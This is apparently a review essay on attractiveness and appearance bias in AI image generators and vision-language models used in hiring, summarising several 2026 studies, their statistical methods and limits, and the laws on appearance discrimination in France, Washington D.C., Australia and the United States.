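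The generated faces were compared with 89,435 photographs of real people. Three programs scored every face for attractiveness. The two main ones were trained on human ratings, one from SCUT-FBP5500 and the other from MEBeauty, a more ethnically varied collection. The third was trained on CelebA's "Attractive" tag. With both main programs, 24 of the 27 generators produced faces that scored significantly higher than the photographs. The average difference was 1.23 standard deviations with the SCUT program and 0.94 with the MEBeauty one.

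The size of that advantage depends on which photographs of real people are used for comparison. It was 1.98 and 1.08 standard deviations against the plain portraits of the Chicago Face Database, but only 0.06 and 0.02 against the photographs in MEBeauty itself.

Human ratings are better evidence of whether people find the faces attractive. Alvero and colleagues cropped 1,374 of the images to an oval without hair or clothes and had 550 American adults rate them from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. Twenty-three of the generators had enough images for a comparison, and the raters found the faces from all of them significantly more attractive than the photographs. The difference ranged from 0.34 points for Stable Diffusion 3 to 2.06 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Generated faces also scored higher than photographs for both sexes and in each of six broad racial groups.

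The researchers also compared the generated faces with a more demanding standard, profile photographs of professional fashion models. The fashion models scored higher on average, but 23% of all generated faces, and 37% of those from prompts for women, scored above the median model. Only the scoring programs rated the faces in this comparison.

Those programs' scores conflict on whether generators make women or men more attractive. The MEBeauty program scored generated women almost one standard deviation above generated men, while the SCUT program scored men slightly higher. A study using only one program would have confidently reported a gender difference that the other contradicts.

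### Racial gaps and the scoring software

The programs' scores were much more consistent for race. On both main measures, faces from prompts for white people scored higher than those for Black and Nigerian people in all 27 generators. All three programs ranked faces from prompts for Nigerian, Black and Ethiopian people lowest of the 14 labels, with Nigerian last. But the SCUT program ranked white faces first, while the MEBeauty program ranked Korean faces first.

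The scoring programs may simply favour white faces. Alvero and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first measured the gap in scores between white and Black people in real photographs, which the generators could not have influenced. The gap was much smaller in these photographs, as the first two columns of figures show. Those figures are in each program's own units, so they can't be compared between rows.

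| Scoring program | White–Black gap, photographs | White–Black gap, generated faces | Extra gain for white faces (standardised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| CelebA | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

The last column comes from the second check:

(generated white − photographed white) − (generated Black − photographed Black)

If a program takes 0.3 points off every Black face, generated or photographed, the deduction cancels out in the second bracket. All three programs still gave a positive result, so generators improved on photographs more for white people than for Black people.

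This rules out a constant penalty, but a program might still respond less to the same improvement on a Black face, as Alvero and colleagues acknowledge. The risk is greatest for the SCUT program, because it was trained only on photographs of Asian and white people. The same result from MEBeauty is harder to dismiss.

Adjusting for differences in age, skin lightness, weight, image blur and 38 other features, such as hair and make-up, left 77% of the white–Black gap with the SCUT program and 99% with the MEBeauty program. The gap vanished with the CelebA program, but that program had also supplied the 38 features, so adjusting for them may have removed part of the attractiveness score itself.

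The exact label in the prompt also affected the scores. Mexican faces scored lower than Hispanic or Latino ones, Indian faces lower than South Asian ones, and Korean faces higher than East Asian ones under both main measures. An audit that used only broad racial categories would miss these differences.

### Are newer generators less biased towards beauty?

The scoring programs rated faces from newer versions of some generators as less exceptional, but the human raters mostly disagreed. The table compares each version with the photographs, with the average of the three programs in one column and the human ratings in the other.

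| Generator | Software gap (standard deviations) | Human gap (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |

Alvero and colleagues suggest that programs trained on real photographs may miss what makes newer generated faces appealing to people. They did not test this, but the programs were imperfect substitutes for human raters. Their scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.48 to 0.61. The SCUT program, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure, fell just short of the 0.50 minimum they had set.

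The three programs also differed on the trend. The MEBeauty program, which matched the human raters best, showed almost no decline between the two OpenAI models (1.24 to 1.15) and a rise between the last two versions of Midjourney (0.54 to 0.68). Much of the average decline came from the CelebA program. The human raters' figures are imprecise too, because they saw only 20 to 59 images from each of these versions, but those figures are no good reason to think that the problem is going away.

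### Judging real candidates after seeing AI-generated ones

Hosoda and colleagues suggested that contrast between candidates makes looks matter more in hiring. Alvero and colleagues used 570 American adults as evaluators to test whether attractive generated faces could make real candidates seem worse by contrast.

Each participant first rated the same four candidates for a customer service job, which showed how strict that participant was. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw eight profiles with ordinary photographs, one saw the same eight people with retouched photographs, and one saw the same written profiles with eight AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. All three groups also saw the same twelve real candidates, mixed in with the eight profiles.

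Participants who had seen the AI-generated faces advanced the twelve real candidates to an interview 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% for those who had seen ordinary photographs (*p* = 0.037). They also rated the candidates about 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness, on seven-point scales. Retouched photographs had no such effect, and participants who had seen them advanced the same candidates 78.2% of the time.

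Participants rated the candidates with AI-generated faces slightly more hireable and trustworthy than those with ordinary photographs, but did not advance them significantly more often (84.8% against 82.5%).

The retouching was very mild, so it would be a mistake to conclude that retouching is harmless and AI-generated faces are not. The retouching smoothed and brightened the skin, and in a calibration test it raised the SCUT score by only 0.127 on a five-point scale. People rated the AI-generated faces 5.75 out of 7 on average, and the ordinary photographs 2.99. Without a comparison group shown real people as attractive as the generated ones, it is unclear whether the effect came from attractiveness or from something else about the AI images.

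The two sets of faces also differed in race and nationality. The real set had two white, two Black, two East Asian, one Hispanic and one South Asian face. The generated set had two Indian, two Brazilian, one Korean, one German, one Black and one American face. People in the earlier rating study had labelled these eight generated faces as AI-generated 79% of the time, so participants might have recognised them as artificial and become suspicious of all the photographs. However, that would not easily explain why they trusted the AI-generated candidates slightly more.

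Contrast would normally grow with each attractive face people see, or be strongest immediately after one. The researchers found no sign of either, but a study of this size could easily miss such differences. The experiment also covered only one job in one sitting. Its faces were chosen to be exceptional, so a generator's typical output may have a smaller effect.

### Where the extra attractiveness comes from

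One possible cause is how developers choose training images. Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from images selected by the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which uses CLIP's description of an image to predict how much people would like it on a scale from 1 to 10. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examined which images the predictor rates highly.

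They started with about 1.2 billion images that had scored at least 4.5 and looked at the captions of those that also passed 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. For each word they calculated its pointwise mutual information with passing:

PMI = log [ P(word and pass) / (P(word) × P(pass)) ]

The result is zero if a word in the caption makes no difference and positive if images with that word in the caption pass more often than expected. Images with captions that mentioned women passed more often than expected, while those with captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often.

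The ratings behind the predictor came from a narrow group. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site. Most of the rest were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87% of the ratings. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and decided how to combine the ratings partly based on his own taste.

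The audit makes it plausible that such a filter changes which people a generator learns to draw, but Taylor and colleagues did not measure how attractive those people were. Their results on race also differ from the ranking in generated faces. Captions that mentioned Asian or African people passed the filter more often than those that mentioned Caucasian or European people, perhaps because captions seldom mention that someone is white.

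*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) offers stronger evidence for a different cause. Developers often tune a generator with a preference model, which is trained to predict which of several pictures people will like best. In the study, 47 participants ranked faces that they believed were all AI-generated, and they tended to place the ones they found more attractive higher. This happened even when both faces being compared were real photographs and the instructions asked only about image quality. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

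Preference models seem to learn the same bias. Mannering and colleagues changed 40 features in celebrity photographs, one at a time, and attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the scores of four of the five preference models. The LAION predictor showed no clear pattern of this kind.

The researchers then used a preference model to guide image generators, and used software to measure how the faces changed. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", guidance raised the average attractiveness score of one generator's pictures from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate set of 300 pictures, guidance turned 61 men into women and three women into men, and most of the people whose apparent age changed became younger.

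This experiment changed the guidance and kept the generator the same, so it shows that optimising for human preferences can make faces more attractive. Such optimisation can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in 2022, before any of these preference models existed, and the SCUT program still scored its faces 1.57 standard deviations above photographs in the audit by Alvero and colleagues. Its training pictures are the more likely source of that difference. Preference tuning may have added to the effect in later generators, but their developers changed the data, filters and tuning together, so comparing released versions can't separate these causes.

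## Which features of appearance sway models, and whom they would hire

A beauty filter changes many features of a face at once. If a model then picks "confident" more often, we can't tell which change mattered, or whether "attractiveness" is anything more than a name for all the changes together. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects by editing one feature at a time.

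### Fifty versions of each face

The researchers started with 500 head-and-shoulders portraits from Google's image generator Imagen 4, covering three age groups, two sexes, five ethnic groups and three body types (thin, normal and obese). The prompts asked for "average-looking" people with neutral expressions, visible pores and minor blemishes, and without make-up or glasses. An image editor then made about 50 versions of each portrait, each meant to change a single feature, for example by adding a beard, acne or a facial tattoo. The researchers checked 90% of the images, found that 98% of those were as intended, and regenerated the failures.

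That made about 25,000 images. Kolli and colleagues tested 34 features in 15,726 of them, to save computing time and to drop edits that were hard to see. Six open models judged every image in 25 scenarios, such as competent or incompetent, honest or fraudulent, and wealthy or poor. As in the filter study, each choice score came from twelve answers.

The main measure is the signed bias shift (SBS), which is the average change in the choice score when a feature is added:

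SBS = (1/*N*) Σ [score for the edited face − score for the original face]

*N* is the number of combinations of face and scenario. An SBS of +0.10 means that the model picked the option the researchers coded as favourable ten percentage points more often when the face was edited. Most of the coding is uncontroversial, but the researchers also coded "extraverted" as favourable over "introverted" and "home owner" over "renter".

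### Clothes had the largest effect

Fifteen of the 34 features accounted for nearly 80% of the total shift, measured by size regardless of direction. If all the features had mattered equally, fifteen would have accounted for 44%, so the bias is concentrated but not confined to two or three features. Clothing had the largest effects, while freckles, moles and hair colour hardly mattered.

The table gives the shifts for some of the features, averaged over all six models and all 25 scenarios.

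| Edit | Young faces | Middle-aged faces | Old faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or evening wear | +0.083 | +0.128 | +0.171 |
| Casual clothes | +0.021 | +0.054 | +0.097 |
| Streetwear | −0.067 | −0.022 | +0.017 |
| Worn or distressed clothes | −0.174 | −0.173 | −0.148 |
| Full beard (men only) | +0.069 | +0.073 | +0.092 |
| Red lipstick (women only) | +0.071 | +0.070 | +0.059 |
| Thick-rimmed glasses | +0.033 | +0.054 | +0.065 |
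| Messy hair | −0.055 | −0.065 | −0.066 |
| Acne | −0.065 | −0.054 | −0.038 |
| Freckles | −0.004 | 0.000 | +0.003 |

Worn clothes hurt people more than business clothes helped them. The median size of the shift was 0.167 for worn clothes and 0.121 for business wear. The contrast was proportionally greater for hair, at 0.054 for messy hair and 0.010 for slicked-back hair. Kolli and colleagues compare this to the human tendency to give bad impressions more weight than good ones, and warn that an audit using only flattering edits would underestimate the bias. The hair comparison is weaker evidence, because messy hair may differ more from an ordinary portrait than slicked-back hair does.

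Clothes don't fit in a head-and-shoulders portrait, so the image editor produced full-length pictures for the clothing edits only. Every clothing shift therefore combines the effects of the outfit and of seeing the whole person. Kolli and colleagues advise readers to keep this in mind, but it affects one of their main findings, that clothes matter more for older people.

Comparing outfits with one another avoids the problem, since all the clothing pictures are full-length. Formal wear scored higher than casual clothes by 0.062 for young people and 0.074 for both middle-aged and old people, so the benefit of dressing up was almost the same at every age. Age mostly changed the starting point. For eight of the nine styles, the shift was between 0.065 and 0.091 higher for old people than for young ones.

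A face takes up less of a full-length picture, which may make wrinkles harder to see. The prompt for the clothing edits also specified the person's gender but not their age, so the editor may have made some old people look younger. But framing can't be the only reason, because adding glasses also helped old people more and didn't require a new view. Old people started with less favourable scores, so any edit had more room to raise them.

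Worn clothes scored 0.195 lower than casual clothes for young people and 0.245 lower for old people. These drops were about three times as large as the gains from formal wear.

### Age and weight mattered more than gender and ethnicity

Kolli and colleagues also compared groups of people by calculating each group's average choice score in every scenario and taking the standard deviation of those averages. Across the scenarios, this standard deviation averaged 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. A standard deviation of 0.030 means a gap of 0.06 between women and men, and 0.075 means a gap of 0.16 to 0.18 between the highest and lowest of the three age groups. Old people and obese people tended to get the less favourable answers.

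In the filter study, gender mattered in more scenarios than age or race did, but that study included many choices between stereotypically male and female jobs. None of the 25 scenarios in *StylisticBias* is a choice between jobs. A model can consistently pick one sex as the better pilot and still rate women and men as equally competent.

The group comparisons are also less reliable than the edits because they compare different faces. Imagen 4 may have given its "obese" or "elderly" people duller skin or sadder expressions than its young, thin ones.

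### The same edit can help one group and harm another

Some features affected men's and women's scores differently. Multiple piercings lowered men's scores by 0.023 and raised women's by 0.011. Long hair lowered men's scores by 0.021 and raised women's by 0.006. A facial tattoo made no significant difference for men but raised women's scores by 0.033. These effects are small, and an audit that averaged over both sexes would understate those of piercings and long hair because the increases and decreases partly cancel.

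Business clothes raised obese people's scores by 0.167 and thin people's by 0.094. Some of that gain could come from the full-length view, but when full-length pictures in business and casual clothes are compared, business clothes still raised scores more for obese people (0.104) than for thin people (0.053). Kolli and colleagues suggest that a strong signal of good self-presentation can partly offset weight bias. Another possibility is that the clothes hid the weight. The prompt for the full-length pictures didn't specify a body type, so the image editor had to base the body on the face, and it might have made people in suits slimmer.

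Ethnic differences were generally smaller. Acne lowered scores by 0.073 for European faces and 0.038 for African faces, perhaps because the blemishes stood out more on lighter skin. Red lipstick and business clothes had similar effects in all five groups.

### How much of this is attractiveness?

Kolli and colleagues did not ask people how attractive the edited faces were. Some edits, such as acne, probably affected the models' answers by changing how attractive the person looked, but others may not have. Park and He found that glasses lowered the predicted chance of someone in CelebA being tagged "Attractive", but in Kolli and colleagues' study, thick-rimmed glasses made the models' answers more favourable on average. Glasses may make a person look more intelligent or educated without making them much more attractive. Business clothes similarly suggest a well-paid job.

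The benchmark can already be used to examine this, because "attractive or unattractive" was one of its 25 scenarios and each model labeled every edited face. If the edits that made a model choose "attractive" more often also made it choose "competent" and "friendly" more often, that would point to a halo effect. If business clothes raised "competent" without raising "attractive", the model would be responding to something other than attractiveness. Human ratings of attractiveness would be better, because a model's own ratings may carry the same bias as its other answers.

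### Why honesty hardly moved

The effects of the edits varied widely by question. The edits raised "stylish" by 0.244 on average and "wealthy" by 0.114, but their effects on "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy" were close to zero. In a statistical model of the results, the type of question explained more of the variation than the type of edit. Kolli and colleagues conclude that models rely on appearance mainly when asked about things people commonly associate with it. In the filter study, however, filtered faces generally got more favourable answers on moral traits too.

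The edits may explain part of the difference. A beauty filter reshapes the nose, chin and lips, while the edits in *StylisticBias* leave the structure of the face alone and change styling, such as clothing. A model could infer different traits from the two kinds of edit, for example wealth from a jacket and honesty from the shape of the mouth.

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the studies also summarise their results differently. The filter study counted every statistically significant change, however small, so it counted DeepSeek's slight dip on "honest" as an effect. On Kolli and colleagues' scale, that dip would be −0.02, which most readers would call close to zero.

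Opposite shifts can also cancel out. Beauty filters are designed to push every face in the same direction, but the 34 edits include both worn and formal clothes. Across the six models, 18% of individual shifts were 0.25 or more in either direction, but the average signed shift was only 0.014. Between any two models, 4 to 12 of the 25 scenarios shifted in opposite directions, mostly those with averages near zero. An average of zero for "honest" could therefore combine one model that rates men with beards as more honest and another that rates them as less honest.

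Cancelling probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because when Kolli and colleagues measured the size of shifts regardless of direction, they were still at most half as large for interpersonal traits such as honesty as for judgements of wealth and style. The human halo effect is likewise weaker for integrity than for social skill. Applying a beauty filter to the same 500 portraits and asking the same questions would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the edits.

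### Faces designed to look competent or trustworthy

There is good evidence that models respond to the structure of a face when asked about character. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) reports 13 experiments with computer-generated faces. Psychologists had developed these faces for research on people. They collected ratings of many faces, worked out statistically which features of shape and texture went with an impression of competence, and then altered faces step by step to look more or less competent. They did the same separately for trustworthiness.

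The result is a series of versions of one face, from very incompetent-looking to very competent-looking. Lehr and colleagues used ten such faces each for competence and trustworthiness. They showed a model two versions of the same face and asked which person was more competent, or more trustworthy. The two versions were 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations apart on the trait, so some pairs looked nearly identical and others obviously different. The researchers varied the order of the pictures, and in half of the trials they instead asked who was more *in*competent or untrustworthy.

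GPT-4o picked the face that people would be expected to pick in 88% of competence judgements and 73% of trustworthiness judgements. It did so most often when the faces differed most. For trustworthiness, it picked the expected face in 97% of the most different pairs, 68% of the middle ones and 53% of the most similar, which is no better than guessing.

The bias extended to related words such as "hardworking" and "sincere", and to photographs of rhesus macaques. When shown one monkey that people had rated as nice-looking and another they had rated as mean-looking, GPT-4o picked the nice-looking one as more trustworthy 66% of the time. Lehr and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had not just memorised published ratings of the human faces. GPT-4o also could not identify the source of those faces when asked.

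GPT-4o also chose the less trustworthy-looking face 69% of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme. When the faces differed most, it did so 91% of the time. Lehr and colleagues first tried a larger set of such questions and dropped those the model would not answer, so the percentages cover only questions it was willing to answer and don't show how often it would refuse such questions in general.

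### Whom would they hire?

Lehr and colleagues then asked for advice on three decisions: whom to hire as president of a large university in the American Midwest, whose technology start-up to invest in, and whom to trust with a retirement portfolio. They repeated this experiment and the basic test of competence with three newer models. The table shows how often each model picked the more competent-looking face.

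| Model | Competence, all pairs | Competence, closest pairs | Decisions, all pairs | Decisions, closest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 70.0% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 84.0% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.5% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

All four models nearly always gave an answer. Claude's results for the decisions cover 529 trials, compared with 540 for each of the other models, so it refused at most about 2% of the time. Lehr and colleagues cite other research in which an OpenAI model strongly associated male-dominated jobs with men but did not favour men for those jobs when it advised on hiring. They suspect that developers have trained models to avoid the best-known forms of discrimination, and that this training has not carried over to judgements based on the shape of someone's face.

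We can infer little from these percentages about how a model would treat a real application. The models saw two faces and, like the students in the 1972 experiment by Dion and colleagues, had no other information. They were instructed to rely on their instincts if unsure. Under those conditions, even a faint preference can decide every case. The hundreds of trials also came from only 30 pairs of pictures, so the p-values are smaller than they should be. GPT-5's results are lopsided enough that they would remain statistically significant after any reasonable correction, but a difference of a few percentage points between two models might not.

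The wording also affected the results. Across the four experiments on human character traits, GPT-4o picked the expected face about 80% of the time when the word was positive and about 72% when it was negative. A test that uses only words like "competent" would therefore find a stronger bias than one that uses words like "inept".

### Did the competent faces look more attractive?

To study attractiveness bias, we need to know whether the faces that looked competent were also attractive. The competence faces come from *Revealing Hidden Gender Biases in Competence Impressions of Faces* (Oh, Buck and Todorov, 2019), which used two sets. In one, the faces that looked more competent were also more attractive. In the other, the researchers removed the influence of attractiveness, and people could still see a difference in competence.

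Lehr and colleagues do not say in their main text that they held attractiveness constant. If they used the first set, some of what they found may be an ordinary halo effect, with the models favouring attractive people. If they used the second, the models were responding to something other than attractiveness. The same uncertainty applies to the trustworthiness faces, because people who look trustworthy also tend to look attractive.

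Even the second set would not be neutral, because with attractiveness removed, the competent-looking faces seemed more confident and more masculine, and people were more likely to classify them as men. The Association for Psychological Science's *Gender Bias Sways How We Perceive Competence in Faces* describes a further test in which 250 people rated the competence of real faces that the researchers had made more or less masculine. The more masculine a man's face was, the more competent it looked. For women's faces this held only up to a point, after which more masculine faces looked less competent.

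As Lehr and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to favour competent-looking faces could therefore favour men without any reference to gender. They did not test this, since the faces they used did not systematically vary in gender or ethnicity. Their design also could not show whether looking competent helps women and men equally. Researchers could use both sets of faces by Oh and colleagues, with male and female versions of each, to separate attractiveness from masculinity and see whether either matters more for one sex.

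### Stronger bias than people, or just more consistent?

Lehr and colleagues also report that GPT-4o may exaggerate the human bias. They used existing human ratings of the competence faces, made on a nine-point scale, to estimate how often people would pick the expected face in the same forced-choice questions. The estimate was 63%, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. For the most different faces, the estimate for people was 64%, compared with 98% for GPT-4o.

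The estimate relies on Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, a method from 1927 for turning ratings into choices. In a common form, the probability that someone prefers face A to face B is

P = Φ[(μᴀ − μʙ) / √(σᴀ² + σʙ²)]

Here μ is a face's average rating, σ is the spread of its ratings, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose A's average is half a point higher than B's. The probability of choosing A is 59% if the ratings of each face have a standard deviation of 1.5, and 88% if the standard deviation is 0.3. Both cases have the same difference in average rating, which is the natural measure of the strength of the bias.

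Human ratings come from many people with different tastes, while GPT-4o's come from one model answering repeatedly. Its answers will therefore vary less, which alone could produce much of the gap. The same problem affects a second comparison, in which the designed level of competence explained 81% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but only 4% in people's. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's greater uniformity may be part of the explanation, and describe the figures as demonstrations rather than precise comparisons.

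Uniformity could still do harm, because an applicant who gets a low rating from one model will get the same rating wherever employers use that model. With human recruiters, an applicant who makes a poor impression on one may do better with the next.

The models also differed from people in how they treated extreme faces. People often rated the faces with the strongest signs of competence as less competent than more moderate ones, perhaps because they looked odd, while GPT-4o rated them the most competent. Some newer models were closer to people. When advising on decisions, Gemini picked the expected face in 96% of pairs 4 standard deviations apart but only 88% of pairs 6 apart.

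### Two pictures of the same candidate

An applicant can choose a better photograph, or edit the one they have, more easily than they can change the shape of their face. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) investigated how far edited pictures can influence the choices of AI models. They tested nine models on choosing a product, a house, a hotel and a job candidate, with 100 original pictures for each task. The job candidates were artificial people.

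The researchers let a program search for edits that swayed the models, rather than choosing which features to test in advance. In their own version of the method, an image editor makes two improved versions of a picture. Three AI judges each compare the two in both orders, and the program discards any vote that changes with the order. Another model uses the judges' explanations of their choices to write new editing instructions for the losing version, and the best of the resulting pictures replaces that version. The process repeats until the votes split about evenly, which suggests that neither picture can be improved much further, or until it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

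The theory behind this treats every picture as having a hidden value, or utility, *U*, for the model that chooses. The chance that it picks picture A over picture B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*U*ᴀ − *U*ʙ))

If the values are equal, the model has a 50% chance of choosing A. The chance rises to 73% if A's value is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Repeated choices between an original and an edited picture therefore show how much value an edit adds, without asking the model for a score.

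A single round of editing, with only a general instruction to make the picture more appealing, significantly affected the models' choices, and searching for better edits increased the effect. The edited pictures also shifted the choices of 154 human participants, so the models were not responding only to flaws that people can't see.

The search could change lighting, background, framing, colours and props, as long as the person or object stayed recognisable. Making the pictures' surroundings more alike before the models chose reduced the effect but did not remove it, which suggests that the surroundings caused some of it. An edited portrait could therefore win because of a tidier background, a smarter jacket or a prettier face. The experiment shows that presentation can sway a model's choice between two pictures of the same person, but it does not measure attractiveness bias.

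It does show how applicants might exploit such a bias. All the searches used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and the researchers then tested the pictures on a range of models. If edits that sway one model also tend to sway others, applicants could use any model they have access to to improve their photographs, without knowing which one an employer uses.

### Pictures alongside written qualifications

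Recruiters who use AI normally give it more than a photograph. Human evaluators probably rely somewhat less on looks when they have relevant information about a candidate, and models may do the same.

Alvero and colleagues ran a hiring experiment to test how AI-generated faces affect people's judgements of real candidates, and they considered giving AI models the same task. They first ran a small pilot using pictures deliberately chosen to be out of place in a job application. The models could identify what was in the pictures when asked directly, but did not consistently take it into account when judging the candidates. The researchers decided not to run the full experiment with models, and they treat the pilot as a technical check rather than as evidence about hiring.

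The pilot did not test attractiveness, and a model might sensibly ignore an irrelevant picture but still react to a face. The pilot is still a reason to interpret negative results cautiously, because a model that gives attractive and unattractive candidates the same score may be treating them fairly or may not have used the photographs at all. Researchers can distinguish these cases by including a picture that should change the decision and checking that it does.

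In other experiments, models sometimes did use a photograph when they also had text. Photographs affected some of the résumé scores in Yu and colleagues' study and the recommended salaries in Chen and colleagues' study, though less consistently than they affected forced choices between two faces. A model that picks the more competent-looking face 97% of the time when given only photographs could still give that face only a small advantage when it also has two careers to compare.

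None of these experiments gave a model the same qualifications with a more and a less attractive photograph of the same person. The 462 pairs of portraits in the filter study would be well suited to such a test. Attaching them to realistic résumés would show how many points a more attractive face adds, and how much more experience would make up the difference.

### Change between model generations

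Two comparisons of older and newer models seem to contradict each other. Kolli and colleagues found weaker effects in Google's Gemma 4 than in Gemma 3, but Lehr and colleagues found a stronger bias in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o.

The edits changed Gemma 4's answers less than Gemma 3's in almost every respect. Shifts of 0.25 or more made up 30% of Gemma 3's total and 13% of Gemma 4's. The average effect of clothing, ignoring direction, fell from 0.176 to 0.088, and the differences between age groups, body types, ethnic groups and genders all shrank. Shifts in judgements of personality fell by up to 58%, but those of wealth and style fell by only 42%. The two models still reacted to much the same scenarios, with a correlation of 0.75 between their average shifts.

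However, the bias grew by one measure, Cohen's *d*, which rose from 0.37 to 0.54 for the overall shift. This measure divides the average shift by how much the shift varies from face to face, and the variation fell proportionally more than the average. Gemma 4's answers therefore moved less on average, but more consistently in the same direction.

It is also unclear whether Gemma 4 responded less strongly than Gemma 3 because it is newer. The Gemma 3 version in the study has 12 billion parameters, while the Gemma 4 version uses the equivalent of about 4 billion at a time. Kolli and colleagues write in their introduction that larger models respond less strongly, but here the smaller model did. Testing versions of similar size would help separate the effect of size from that of newer training.

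OpenAI's models changed in the other direction. GPT-4o chose the person with the more competent-looking face in 75% of decisions, and GPT-5 did so in 97%. Lehr and colleagues had thought that a model with better reasoning might recognise that faces are poor evidence and disregard them, but GPT-5 did not. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also more biased than GPT-4o in their decisions, although Claude did not differ from GPT-4o in simple judgements of competence.

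Much of GPT-5's increase came from the pairs that looked most alike. In these pairs, GPT-4o chose the more competent-looking face no more often than chance, while GPT-5 chose it 91% of the time. GPT-5 may give more weight to how competent a face looks, or it may detect differences between faces that GPT-4o missed. In a test with no other information and no option to decline, a model that detects smaller differences will appear more biased even if it gives faces no more weight.

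Kolli and colleagues measured how much a model's answer about one person changes when that person's appearance changes, while Lehr and colleagues measured how reliably a model picks one of two faces. A newer model could therefore improve on the first measure and get worse on the second. Giving both tests to successive models from the same company would show whether this happens. It would also update the evidence, since neither study covers the leading models released in late 2026.

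## When favouring attractive people is unlawful, and what reduces the bias

In most countries an employer can lawfully reject an applicant for being plain, because looks are not a protected attribute. Only a few places protect appearance in general, but some protect specific aspects of it. Britain treats severe disfigurement as a disability, and Michigan and New York City forbid discrimination based on height or weight.

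### Where the law names appearance

France has banned appearance discrimination since 2001, when the Assemblée nationale adopted a text adding physical appearance to the country's employment and criminal law. The ban covers recruitment and both direct and indirect discrimination, according to French Business Law's *Article L1132-1 of the French Labour Code*, an English translation of the main provision. The 2001 text also made discrimination easier to prove. Once a worker presents facts that suggest it, the employer has to show that the decision had objective reasons. A test in which the same résumé scored higher with a more attractive photograph could be such a fact. Employers may still set appearance requirements that a job genuinely needs.

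The District of Columbia protects "personal appearance", which the D.C. Council's *§ 2–1401.02. Definitions* defines as a person's outward appearance, including bodily characteristics, dress and grooming. The D.C. Municipal Regulations' *Personal Appearance Guidelines* apply this to recruitment, hiring and promotion. Employers may require uniforms or cleanliness, and may set other standards if they apply them uniformly and for a reasonable business purpose. That exception would probably not cover an employer whose model scores attractive faces higher by accident, because the employer has not set attractiveness as a standard.

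In the Australian state of Victoria, the *Equal Opportunity Act 2010* protects people from discrimination based on "physical features", which it defines as "height, weight, size or other bodily characteristics". The Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission's *Physical features* includes facial features, and gives the example of a company that refuses someone a front-of-house job because of a prominent birthmark. Employers may select on physical features for acting, modelling and similar work, or where this is necessary to protect health, safety or property.

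The Australian Capital Territory uses nearly the same definition as Victoria. Belgium's 2007 anti-discrimination law covers physical characteristics, and a few American cities, such as Madison, Wisconsin, ban discrimination based on physical appearance.

These laws have produced few victories in court, at least in Australia. Meagher (2019), in *Should physical features discrimination be prohibited?*, searched more than 23 years of decisions from Victoria and about two years of decisions from the Australian Capital Territory. One claim had succeeded and at least 45 had failed. The successful claimant received 2,500 Australian dollars for an employer's humiliating remarks about her weight, so nobody had won a case about being refused a job because of their looks. But the count makes the law look weaker than it is. Sixteen police officers brought nearly identical cases over one grooming standard.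 The tribunal found the standard discriminatory, but another law authorised it. Only six of the decisions concerned physical features alone, and the count excludes complaints settled without a hearing.

Discrimination is hard to prove under these laws because attractiveness is not itself a physical feature, so a claimant has to point to a specific one, such as a nose, jaw or body shape. Meagher imagines a plain man who loses a job to Hugh Grant and Colin Firth. The two actors look quite different, so the plain man would struggle to say which of his own features had counted against him.

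AI could make this discrimination easier to prove. A tribunal can rerun a model with an edited photograph to see whether the decision changes, which it can't do with a manager. Australian law also forbids unconscious discrimination, so an employer could not defend itself by saying that nobody meant the model to consider looks. The applicant would still need access to the model, or help from a regulator that had access.

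### When a bias about looks becomes sex discrimination

Even where the law does not protect looks, favouring attractive people can be unlawful if it harms people of one sex, race or age group. In the United States, the usual claim against automated decisions is disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. Yu and colleagues describe how this works under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers sex and race but not age.

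Suppose 200 men and 200 women with similar qualifications send in applications with photographs, and a model selects 100 of the men and 70 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, a ratio of 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold of the "four-fifths rule" that American regulators use as a rough test. The model selects 96 men and 92 women when the employer reruns it without the photographs, so the photographs caused most of the gap.

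The employer then has to show that using the photographs is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it can, the applicants may win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have worked as well and done less harm. Here the obvious alternative is the same model without photographs.

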